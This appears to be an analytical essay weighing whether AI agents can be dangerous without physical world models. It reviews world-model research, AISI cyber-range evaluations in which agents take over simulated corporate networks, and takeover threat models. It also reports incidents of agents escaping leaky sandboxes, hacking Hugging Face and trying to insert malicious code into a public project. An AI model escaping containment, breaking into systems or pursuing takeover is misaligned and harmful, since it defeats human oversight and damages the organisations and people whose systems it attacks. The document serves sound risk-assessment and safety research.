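# Dangerous AI Capabilities That Need Social and Digital Rather Than Physical World Models

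## What is the disagreement about?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies now also use these models as agents, giving them tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account to pursue a task over many steps. These agents work in digital environments, such as a company's network, a codebase, a chat or a trading system, which they read and change through text or code.

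Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI agents can become without a good understanding of the physical world. Some skeptics point out that language models understand it badly, and conclude that agents built on them will stay too limited to threaten anyone on a large scale. A common reply is that hacking, software sabotage, persuasion, fraud and financial manipulation all happen in text and code, which language models know best. The skeptics answer that hacked computers are bad, but a true catastrophe means moving matter, which would require robust physical competence.

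### Predicting words and predicting consequences

A language model gets its skill from vast amounts of text. The next word is uncertain, but a language has a finite number of words, so the model can give each one a probability and choose among the likely ones. Developers then train the model further by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the kind people prefer. When the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can run or check it, so nobody has to rate it.

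Yann LeCun, the most prominent of the skeptics, thinks this recipe leaves out something essential. He is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, for work on neural networks. What he misses is a world model: an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. He gives the idea a compact form in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with a Google executive. Take the state of the world at time t and an action that the system imagines taking. A world model predicts the state at time t + 1:

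next state = f(current state, action)

A system with such a function can plan by setting a goal state, predicting the results of different sequences of actions, and carrying out the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. LeCun argues that a pure language model does none of this, because it produces one word after another without searching among alternatives. He grants that some newer systems do a primitive version, in which the model generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best.

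The state in the formula can be digital or social as well as physical. It could be a folder of files, where the action is deleting one and the next state is a broken program. It could also be a conversation, where the state includes what the other person believes and the action is a message. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that any system that acts "in the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His opponents therefore can't answer him by saying that world models only matter for robots. They have to show that agents already have a good enough model of the digital world, or that they can act competently there without one.

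### LeCun's two conclusions

LeCun thinks language models are weakest at dealing with the physical world. "They are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world," he told an audience in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His usual evidence is robots. At the Seoul event, also covered in Jo's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026), he noted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, yet robots still struggle with household chores that a 10-year-old can do without training. Similarly, no one has a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

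Part of LeCun's explanation is about data. As he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends the brain roughly a million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as all the text that goes into a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. The rest of his explanation is about predictability. If you balance a pen on your hand and let go, you know that it will fall but not in which direction. A model can assign a probability to each item in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn an abstract representation, leave out the details that no one could predict, and make their predictions within that representation.

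The byte count is a weaker argument about danger than it looks. It shows how little of the physical world reaches a model through text, but text describes a computer network much more fully, since commands, logs, source code and messages are most of what an intruder or an administrator ever sees of one. LeCun concedes much of this for coding and mathematics, which he calls narrow cases. He told Gamble that in them "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning." He also told Manyika that he spent years trying to make systems predict video because he hoped that a system that learned to predict its data would come to understand the underlying structure. If that hope is reasonable for video, it seems reasonable to expect that a model that learns to predict code and conversation will pick up some of the structure of software and of people, though finding out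 how much will take experiments.

LeCun draws two conclusions from this, and they are in tension. One is that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. At Brown, he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on the idea that they will, and he called that idea "complete BS". He still has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, and he thinks the field might, at the very best, be on a good path towards that within five years. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so he has a commercial stake in the argument. But he made it before he had that stake, insisting in a May 2025 interview, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that "just scaling up" language models would never produce human-level intelligence.

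LeCun also told the Brown audience that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. He called that a very bad way to produce an action and added that "it might be dangerous". This warning is hard to reconcile with using his views to show that language models are harmless, because a system too limited to match a human mind can still delete the wrong database.

LeCun is nonetheless relaxed about the risks. He said in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In an interview with Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), he was equally untroubled by a run of incidents with rogue agents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models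 and data. He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but a leak explains only how the agents got out. Their ability to then break into another company is what bears on what language models can do.

His confidence in safeguards is also hard to reconcile with his technical critique. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further on chosen examples) so that they do not give dangerous answers. But in a 2025 talk he had criticized language models because their safety depends on fine-tuning, and had called for systems that are safe by design. He also told Manyika that fine-tuning always leaves a long tail of unusual questions on which a model that had seemed smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". If he is right,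 safety training presumably also leaves a long tail of unusual questions on which it fails.

Other critics of language models see the same weakness and are alarmed by it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has for years likened the models to bulls in a china shop. *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) argues that giving the models internet access as agents has made them fundamentally more dangerous because, smart or not, they lack the common sense "to refrain from harm". A month earlier, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) called on companies to withdraw such agents as they would a car with defective brakes. His argument is a good reason to expect careless damage, but a much weaker reason to expect a planned seizure of power, which would require the foresight that he and LeCun think the models lack.

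### The reply and the rejoinder

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, sees the same agents as the central threat from AI. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he names breaches of computer security and the manipulation of human behaviour as the forms that threat would take, and neither requires a robot.

The idea that AIs could be dangerous without bodies is older than today's agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, asks "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He answers that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying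 to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those humans, and so we should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

The comparison answers the objection that AIs have no bodies, but it largely assumes away LeCun's objection that they don't understand the physical world. Karnofsky's imagined AI can do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer. A remote worker isn't physically present, but she still has a physical world model. She knows that pens fall, that trucks need fuel and that a factory can't move overnight. An agent that was excellent with code and poor at physics would be a weaker adversary than the people on Karnofsky's other planet. How much weaker depends on how much of the physical work other people or existing machines could do for it.

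A third objection applies even if the AI understands physics perfectly. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines could one day surpass the best humans, but disputes stories in which they then exterminate us within a few years. He thinks the people who write these stories extend the idea of hacking a computer to the physical world, and assume that the smarter player can always find a way to win, as in chess. But hauling the material for a machine civilization across the globe takes a long time however clever the planner is, and someone may notice the preparations for a coordinated attack. Kaveh argues that more intelligence would shorten some of these delays but not eliminate them.

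Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, applies the same doubt to recent events. He considers agents that escape sandboxes, hack companies and probe government websites a serious concern, but does not accept that they foreshadow a future in which rogue AI overthrows governments by military force. As an example of the view he rejects, he quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face incident. She describes a swarm of rogue agents that gradually comes to control an AI company and the development of its future systems, until governments and militaries may depend entirely on those systems and the swarm can seize hard power. In this scenario, people hand over the running of their armies, so the AI does not have to build its own. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AI could do and partly about whether people would give it that control.

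### Four premises

The reply needs four premises to get from "language models are good with text and code" to "agents that run on them could cause a catastrophe".

1. Digital environments demand less of a world model than the physical world does, or they demand a kind that text can supply.
2. Models are already capable in those environments.
3. That capability can do grave harm.
4. The harm can become catastrophic without the AI having physical competence of its own.

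Unlike the other premises, premise 1 is an explanation and a forecast. Refuting it would not by itself refute premise 2, because if agents can already break into networks, they can do so with or without a proper world model. Premise 1 matters for predicting whether digital skill will keep growing without a new kind of AI, and whether agents will stay reliable through long operations in unfamiliar systems.

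Premise 2 is a question of fact. LeCun's concession about coding covers only part of it, because writing a program on request is different from breaking into a stranger's network or talking a stranger out of money. Premise 3 depends on defenders as much as on attackers. According to Jo, LeCun thinks better safeguards can contain the cyber risks, which he could believe while fully accepting premise 2.

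Skeptics mostly respond by disputing premise 4, which depends heavily on the words "of its own". A person who follows an AI's instructions supplies a body and a lifetime of physical knowledge, as does a criminal who uses an AI for the digital half of a plan. A water pump that takes commands over a network supplies the machinery. The AI's ignorance of physics therefore protects us only when no one and nothing else makes up for it. Steckler comes close to accepting the first three premises while rejecting the fourth, at least when the catastrophe is a military takeover.

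### Harm, catastrophe, takeover

People on both sides often treat three claims as one: that AI can cause harm, that it can cause a catastrophe, and that it can take over for good. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others. The Hugging Face hack shows that AI can cause harm, and LeCun disputes only who is to blame. A catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a whole society, with mass deaths or the long failure of something that millions of people need to live. A reckless agent or a malicious user could cause one without the AI having plans, and people could recover afterwards. In an AI takeover, humans permanently lose control over the future to AI systems.

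By "defeat," Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He excludes subtle manipulation and a public that is merely less well informed, and adds that if propaganda, unemployment and unrest were the worst that AI could bring, he would probably still be working on poverty. Showing that AI can run a disinformation campaign therefore does not by itself support his argument. Likewise, LeCun's dismissal of takeover as science fiction does not address the fear of a long power cut, and someone who fully accepts Kaveh's case against extinction can still expect large losses from digital-only harm, which an AI does entirely through computers and messages.

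The claims also differ in how much physical competence they require. Stealing data or money takes almost none. Causing a catastrophe may take some, depending on the type of catastrophe and who else is helping. Unlike the others, takeover has to last, so it also requires working infrastructure. An attacker can cripple a power grid and leave, but an AI that meant to rule would still need the grid, the chip factories, and the people or robots who repair them.

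## Is a computer network easier to model than the physical world?

A computer network is easier to model than the physical world in most respects. It has discrete states, people have written a great deal about how networks behave, and an agent can usually find out what a command does by running it. The last advantage matters most, because an agent that can see the result doesn't have to predict it. But this advantage shrinks in a private network with an alert owner, which is where a dangerous agent would often have to work.

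### Five differences

| Feature | Computer network | Physical world |
|---|---|---|
| State | Discrete: a file exists or it doesn't | Continuous: positions, forces, textures |
| Text about it | Manuals, source code, logs, recorded sessions | Descriptions that omit most of what a person sees and feels |
| Feedback | Often instant and exact, such as an error message | Often slow and noisy, and only through sensors |
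| Copying and resetting | Cheap for most software | Rarely possible |
| A failed attempt | Costs almost nothing in a test copy, but can be serious on a live system | Can break equipment or hurt someone |

In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested how well language models can predict an environment that is discrete and follows rules. They recorded 40,000 sessions of ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands, and trained two small language models to predict the game's next reply. Both models got the reply exactly right more than 99% of the time. LeCun often cites robots' inability to do chores like these as evidence against language models. The outcomes of the chores are easy to predict once a game reduces them to a short list of objects and commands, so the hard part for a robot is presumably seeing and moving.

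Software isn't always this predictable. The same approach scored 77% to 79% on a simulated online shop with a wide range of products, and about 49% on a collection of software tools whose replies can contain almost anything. A company network has both predictable parts, such as a file system that follows strict rules, and less predictable ones, such as an employee's inbox.

People have also left records of software in the form that a world model needs. A saved terminal session pairs each command with the computer's response, or in LeCun's terms, each action with the next state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a language model trained on more than 10 million records of interactions with software to predict how software will respond. Some records came from public recordings and logs, but the main source was a set of machines the team built for the purpose, where agents continuously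 produced new records by working through automatically generated tasks. Nobody can run a kitchen or a chemical plant this way to produce records.

Being able to try out actions in a perfect copy of an environment before committing to them has so far helped agents less than one might expect. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact clone of the environment to experiment in while they solved puzzles, navigated rooms and controlled a simulated robot arm. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most did slightly worse on average with the clone than without it, and some hardly ever used it. These were visual tasks and 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about how today's agents would use a copy of a network. Still, it suggests that copies have been more useful for training agents than for helping them think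 ahead.

### Looking instead of predicting

An agent at a terminal can list a folder before deleting anything in it, check which version of a program is installed, or run a test and read the error message. In each case it observes something it would otherwise have to predict. Because these observations keep correcting its picture of the current state, the agent only has to predict about one step ahead, and only well enough to choose a sensible next command.

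In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun gave the example of someone travelling from an office in New York to Paris. She can't plan the whole trip in detail, because she doesn't know how long it will take to find a taxi or how bad the traffic will be. She has to plan roughly, start acting and replan on the way. LeCun said nobody knows how to train an AI to learn the right levels of planning, from catching a plane down to moving the muscles that get you out of a chair. An agent in a terminal doesn't have to plan at the level of muscle movements, because one command can copy a thousand files.

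*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the real system's replies matter. An agent playing ALFWorld completed 93% of its tasks when the real game answered its commands. When a language model made up the replies instead, the agent appeared to complete 97%, but only 3% of those attempts succeeded when the researchers replayed the commands in the real game. In one case, the agent had typed a command that the game doesn't support, the language model had replied that the object was now in place, and everything the agent did afterwards depended on that false reply.

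The agent could therefore play well in a world that the stand-in could hardly simulate. Long and colleagues got much better simulations by giving the stand-in organised notes, compiled from 40 recorded games, and a running record of the current state. The agent then completed 88% of its tasks in simulation and 85% on replay, but this was still worse than using the real game.

### Do small errors add up?

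A well-known argument of LeCun's is that language models are hopeless at long tasks because their errors compound. Suppose that each token a model writes (a word or a piece of one) has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer. The probability that an answer of T tokens is entirely correct is then

(1 − e)^T

This probability halves about every 70 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 with 0.1%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that they are never corrected. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that errors concentrate in a few key tokens and that models routinely correct what they wrote earlier. Models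 now write working programs far longer than 700 tokens, so either the error rate has become tiny or the formula doesn't describe them.

For an agent, the natural unit is a step rather than a token. Suppose a task takes 32 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins everything:

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

The agent succeeds 19% of the time. Now suppose that it notices each error and tries that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the agent gets through the step 99.75% of the time:

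0.9975^32 ≈ 0.92

The agent is no more skilled at any single step, yet it now succeeds 92% of the time. This is the best argument that agents can manage long operations in software without a good world model. It assumes that errors are visible, harmless and independent, and it is quite sensitive to all three:

- If the agent notices only half of its errors, it succeeds 43% of the time.
- If it notices them all, but half of its second attempts fail because it repeats the original misunderstanding, it succeeds 44% of the time.
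- If one error in ten is fatal, perhaps because it destroys a file that the agent needs, it succeeds 79% of the time.

It is still unclear how well real agents recover from errors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time fitted METR's results well. As with the 32 steps without retries, the chances multiply, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took this constant failure rate as a sign that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

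Ord has since changed his mind. After a new analysis of the data by Hamilton (2026), he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it gets. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this kind of data can't show how the failure rate changes during a task. Some tasks are easier than others, and averaging over easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Zhao then checked how often repeated runs of the same task end the same way. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, though they could also mean that human time is a poor guide to difficulty. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

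For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR also read transcripts of failed runs. They found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to go looking for relevant information.

### Inside someone else's network

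The 92% figure applies much better to a friendly test environment than to a stranger's network. A network's true state is mostly hidden, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that each call to an outside tool can change things the agent cannot directly observe.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using a version of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT equipment, user accounts and support requests. This version has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows that run where the agent can't see them. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee and sees only a message that the assignment succeeded. Because the employee now has more than three items, a hidden workflow lowers his security clearance. That triggers a second hidden workflow, which takes away any equipment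 his new clearance doesn't cover.

Four leading models from late 2025 completed 22% to 38% of the 50 long tasks in this system, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. When Gupta and colleagues also gave the models a log of every change to the database, they completed 14% to 30% without breaking a constraint. The models also scored below 30% at predicting which changes a command would cause.

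This is strong evidence that being discrete doesn't make software easy to model. It is less direct evidence about danger, because the models are a year old and an intruder can ignore most of the rules that a good employee has to follow. The relevant figure for an intruder may therefore be closer to 38% than to 2%. But some hidden rules exist to catch intruders, and an agent that can't foresee side effects will break those too.

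A defended network undermines each assumption behind the 92%. Errors become harder to see when a defender plants decoys, such as a fake server or password file that no honest employee would touch, because using one looks like a success to the agent. Errors stop being harmless when a failed login sets off an alarm, or when the agent deletes something it can't restore. They also stop being independent once a person responds to the alarm by closing accounts and disconnecting machines, which makes every later step harder. Looking around becomes risky too, since every query can leave a trace in a log. And a private system has no published manual, so the agent has to learn its rules while operating in it.

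None of the experiments in this section includes a defender who watches and responds, and Ord noted that METR's tasks also left out interaction with other agents. The best evidence on the effect of such defenders comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks built for testing attackers or defenders.

Compounding errors protect each potential victim much better than they protect victims in general, because an attacker may not mind which target it breaks into. A 19% chance of success is far too low for a company that needs its agent to work. But if an attacker's agent has a 19% chance against one company, and its failures neither get it caught nor warn the others, it has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one of ten similar companies.

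### How well do models predict software?

The Qwen Team ran the broadest test. They took 2,170 moments from real sessions in which leading models had used software in seven kinds of digital environment, including terminals, web pages and phone apps. They hid the software's response and had each model being tested predict it. Another model compared the prediction with the real response and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best overall score was 58.7, for the team's own specially trained model, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These are ratings, not percentages of correct answers, and the judge did not penalize errors in details that nobody could predict, such as timestamps.

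Scores varied a lot between environments. The best model got 68 on software engineering but only 38 on web search, where the right answer depends on web pages that keep changing. The models were worst at predicting the facts in a reply, while its format was among the things they predicted best. When the Qwen Team ran the last stage of training on terminal sessions alone, predictions also improved by 5 to 12 points in the other three text-based environments. That suggests the model had learned something general about how software responds, as well as facts about terminals.

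These ratings are for single predictions. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), reports that text-based world models become substantially less accurate as they chain more predictions together, as happened in the made-up ALFWorld games.

Average results are also a poor guide to how a model performs when someone wants its prediction to be wrong. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 700 short terminal scripts written to cause wrong predictions, 100 for each of seven weaknesses. Two text-based world models, a smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, had to predict each script's exact output and its exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished normally. The correct answers came from running the scripts in a sandbox.

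Across all 700 scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 48% of the outputs exactly and Meta's model 23%. Qwen-AgentWorld did worst on scripts that check the surrounding environment, such as the state of a network connection, where it got 95% of the outputs wrong. Because 87% of the scripts finished normally, a model that always predicted success would have done nearly as well on exit codes as Qwen-AgentWorld, which got 91% right. On the few scripts that ended in an error, it got only 31% of the exit codes right.

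This optimism could cause damage. Imgrund and colleagues describe a clean-up script that relies on a setting that only some machines have. The world model treats the setting as present and approves the script, which then deletes part of the operating system. Both models also underestimated how long programs would take in 95% of cases. Training data may be part of the cause. The training data for *MLE-World* (2026), a model that predicts the results of machine-learning programs, includes failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs.

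Some of these weaknesses should disappear as models improve. Qwen-AgentWorld already predicted 91% of outputs exactly for scripts that looked like a familiar algorithm but behaved differently. Imgrund and colleagues consider four other weaknesses fundamental: running times that no method can predict for every program, random results, details missing from the training data, and facts about the outside environment. An agent may still be able to get around a limit that is fundamental for a predictor. For example, nobody can deduce from a script whether a particular machine has a certain network connection, but an agent can find out with one command. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that agents look up such values and pass them to the simulator. They also knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on a world model, so the attack is mostly a warning about future designs. Today's agents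 mostly act without simulating the result first, so they avoid this kind of deception but get no warning before running a command they can't undo.

### Does practice in software count as grounding?

LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, meaning contact with an environment and not just descriptions of one. But he conceded that "it doesn't need to be physical reality. It could be simulated."

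Developers already train agents by trial and error in software. The agent types a command, a machine runs it, and the agent's reward depends on whether the task gets done. This is arguably better than grounding an agent in a simulation, because the machine is real. A robot trained in a simulator has to cope with a real floor that behaves differently, but an agent trained on a real Linux system will find the same system on many of the servers it might later attack.

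The Qwen Team go further, citing a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. If so, an agent's general skill with software is evidence that it has learned a world model of software, even if nobody designed one. The team also found that training a model to predict how software responds before training it to act improved its performance on seven tests of agents. LeCun could fairly cite this as support for his view that prediction matters, but the model making the predictions was a language model.

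LeCun can reasonably answer that ordinary trial and error rewards an agent for choosing actions that work, so the agent may learn which command usually comes next without learning what the command does. The Qwen Team itself says that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and has neglected predicting their results. The agents in Gupta and colleagues' test behaved much like this, issuing valid commands without knowing their side effects.

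Even so, language models predict many consequences of their actions in software well, so LeCun goes too far when he tells Gamble that they are "completely incapable" of doing so. They predict other consequences badly, and do worst in systems whose rules they have never seen. Practice on ordinary machines teaches them little about one company's private workflows, and nothing about physical properties such as the weight of a pallet. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents could discover hidden rules by making small test changes and watching what happens. An employee's agent can do this with permission, while an intruder's agent risks getting caught with each test.

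## How far can AI agents break into and sabotage computer systems on their own?

In tests, the best agents of late 2026 can take over a small but well-secured company network without human help at any stage. Those tests don't include defenders who would monitor a real network and respond to attacks. Spies and criminals already use agents to do most of the work of breaking into real systems, though the known attacks have been easy to notice and many have relied on old, avoidable weaknesses. There is less evidence on sabotage. In July 2026 an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a person stopped it.

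### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder rarely gets from outside a network to its most valuable machine in one step. A typical intrusion has about five stages. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a real operation that went through all of them.

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder finds out which machines and programs the target runs, and which of them look weak.
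2. Entry: the intruder uses a weakness in one of those programs, or a stolen password, to run commands on a first machine.
3. Collecting credentials: that machine often holds passwords or digital keys that other machines accept.
4. Moving through the network: the intruder uses the credentials to reach more machines and more powerful accounts, ideally an administrator's account that controls all the others.
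5. Payoff: the intruder copies data, locks it for ransom, alters it or destroys it.

Security researchers call a weakness in software a vulnerability, and a piece of code that takes advantage of one an exploit.

Intrusions are hard because they require a long chain of steps, each of which depends on what the intruder found earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, at first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. These challenges mostly don't test whether an agent can complete a long chain of steps. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

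### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test how well agents carry out an entire attack. It simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The agent starts with access to the network and has to find a route that the designers planted. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that describes the range, estimates 14, so the comparison with humans is rough.

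With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps. An expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the last ten steps contain more than half of the work.

Larger token budgets helped a lot. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, and the researchers found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. An attacker can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

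Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026 it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

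The way errors compound helps to explain how quickly agents went from never finishing to finishing more often than not. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an agent would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry. But LeCun's argument that errors compound over long tasks gives little comfort about the future, because small improvements in reliability also compound and can double the number of successful attacks.

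The range had no active defenders, lacked many ordinary defensive tools, and did not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### How fast are agents improving?

Like METR, AISI measures progress by how long the tasks that agents can complete would take a human. Its tasks are narrower, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single self-contained system. The researchers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. They use a model's success rates across all the tasks to calculate its cyber time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes.

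The researchers then fit an exponential curve to the best models at each point in time. In February 2026 they estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024:

horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t / 4.7)

At that rate the horizon grows about sixfold in a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which gives slightly less than threefold growth per year.

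Newer models have improved faster than even the faster trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would take nearly two years at 4.7 months each. But less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at the set's six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

That success also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it runs out of hard tasks. The longest task takes 12 hours, and when a model solves nearly everything, nobody can tell how long a task would have to be for the model to fail. To keep the horizon measurable, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the largest budget on The Last Ones, so the results understate what the models can do. The trend seems fairly robust. Leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between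 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on general software tasks imply 4.2 months. But the tasks are all narrow, so the horizon measures skill at the separate stages of an intrusion better than the ability to join them together.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack route. It also follows many practices security experts recommend: the corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, the most powerful accounts have a dedicated workstation, and each machine runs software that looks for malicious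 activity.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents started on a machine connected to a network, without a working account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the network's research part. AISI gave them only this objective. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range [the test network] to hold for a lot longer."

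*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents guessed how the protected services worked and ran experiments to check their guesses. They also combined clues from different machines, and wrote new tools or fixed ones that didn't work. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A year earlier, leading models had done badly in a company system with hidden rules, mostly because they could not foresee the side effects of their commands. The Astra models also faced an undocumented system, and they worked out enough of its behaviour to get through it. It is hard to design an informative experiment without some idea of what the possible outcomes would mean, which suggests that the models had some understanding of the system. This doesn't prove that they have a world model in LeCun's sense, since they may simply be good at gathering information.

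The most important of several caveats to this result is that there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. The protective software worked automatically, but the agents ran experiments on the servers for fifteen hours, which would have given a team a long time to notice them and shut them out.

The agents also had an easier start than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly, so they did not have to break into the outward-facing machines first. The result is therefore weaker evidence about stage 2, entry, than about later stages. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

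Zero Energy also differs from most companies' networks in that it is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old software. It could be easier to attack than a real company because it lacks cloud providers' defences, or harder because it has no forgotten servers or employees who reuse passwords, which are some of an intruder's best openings.

Finally, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards therefore make a big difference to what an ordinary customer can do with the model, though a customer can keep rephrasing a request and trying again. They matter much less for what an agent could do if it, or someone with full control of it, tried to attack.

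AISI also said its result might understate the danger, because the agent could have done better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering it.

The range had a single goal, so broader tests are a useful comparison. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges against Sol's 14%, 30% against 15% on medium ones, and 39% against 17% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the categories are only a loose guide to what models find difficult. Still, Astra's results on these tests suggest much less mastery than the 12 out of 12 on the range.

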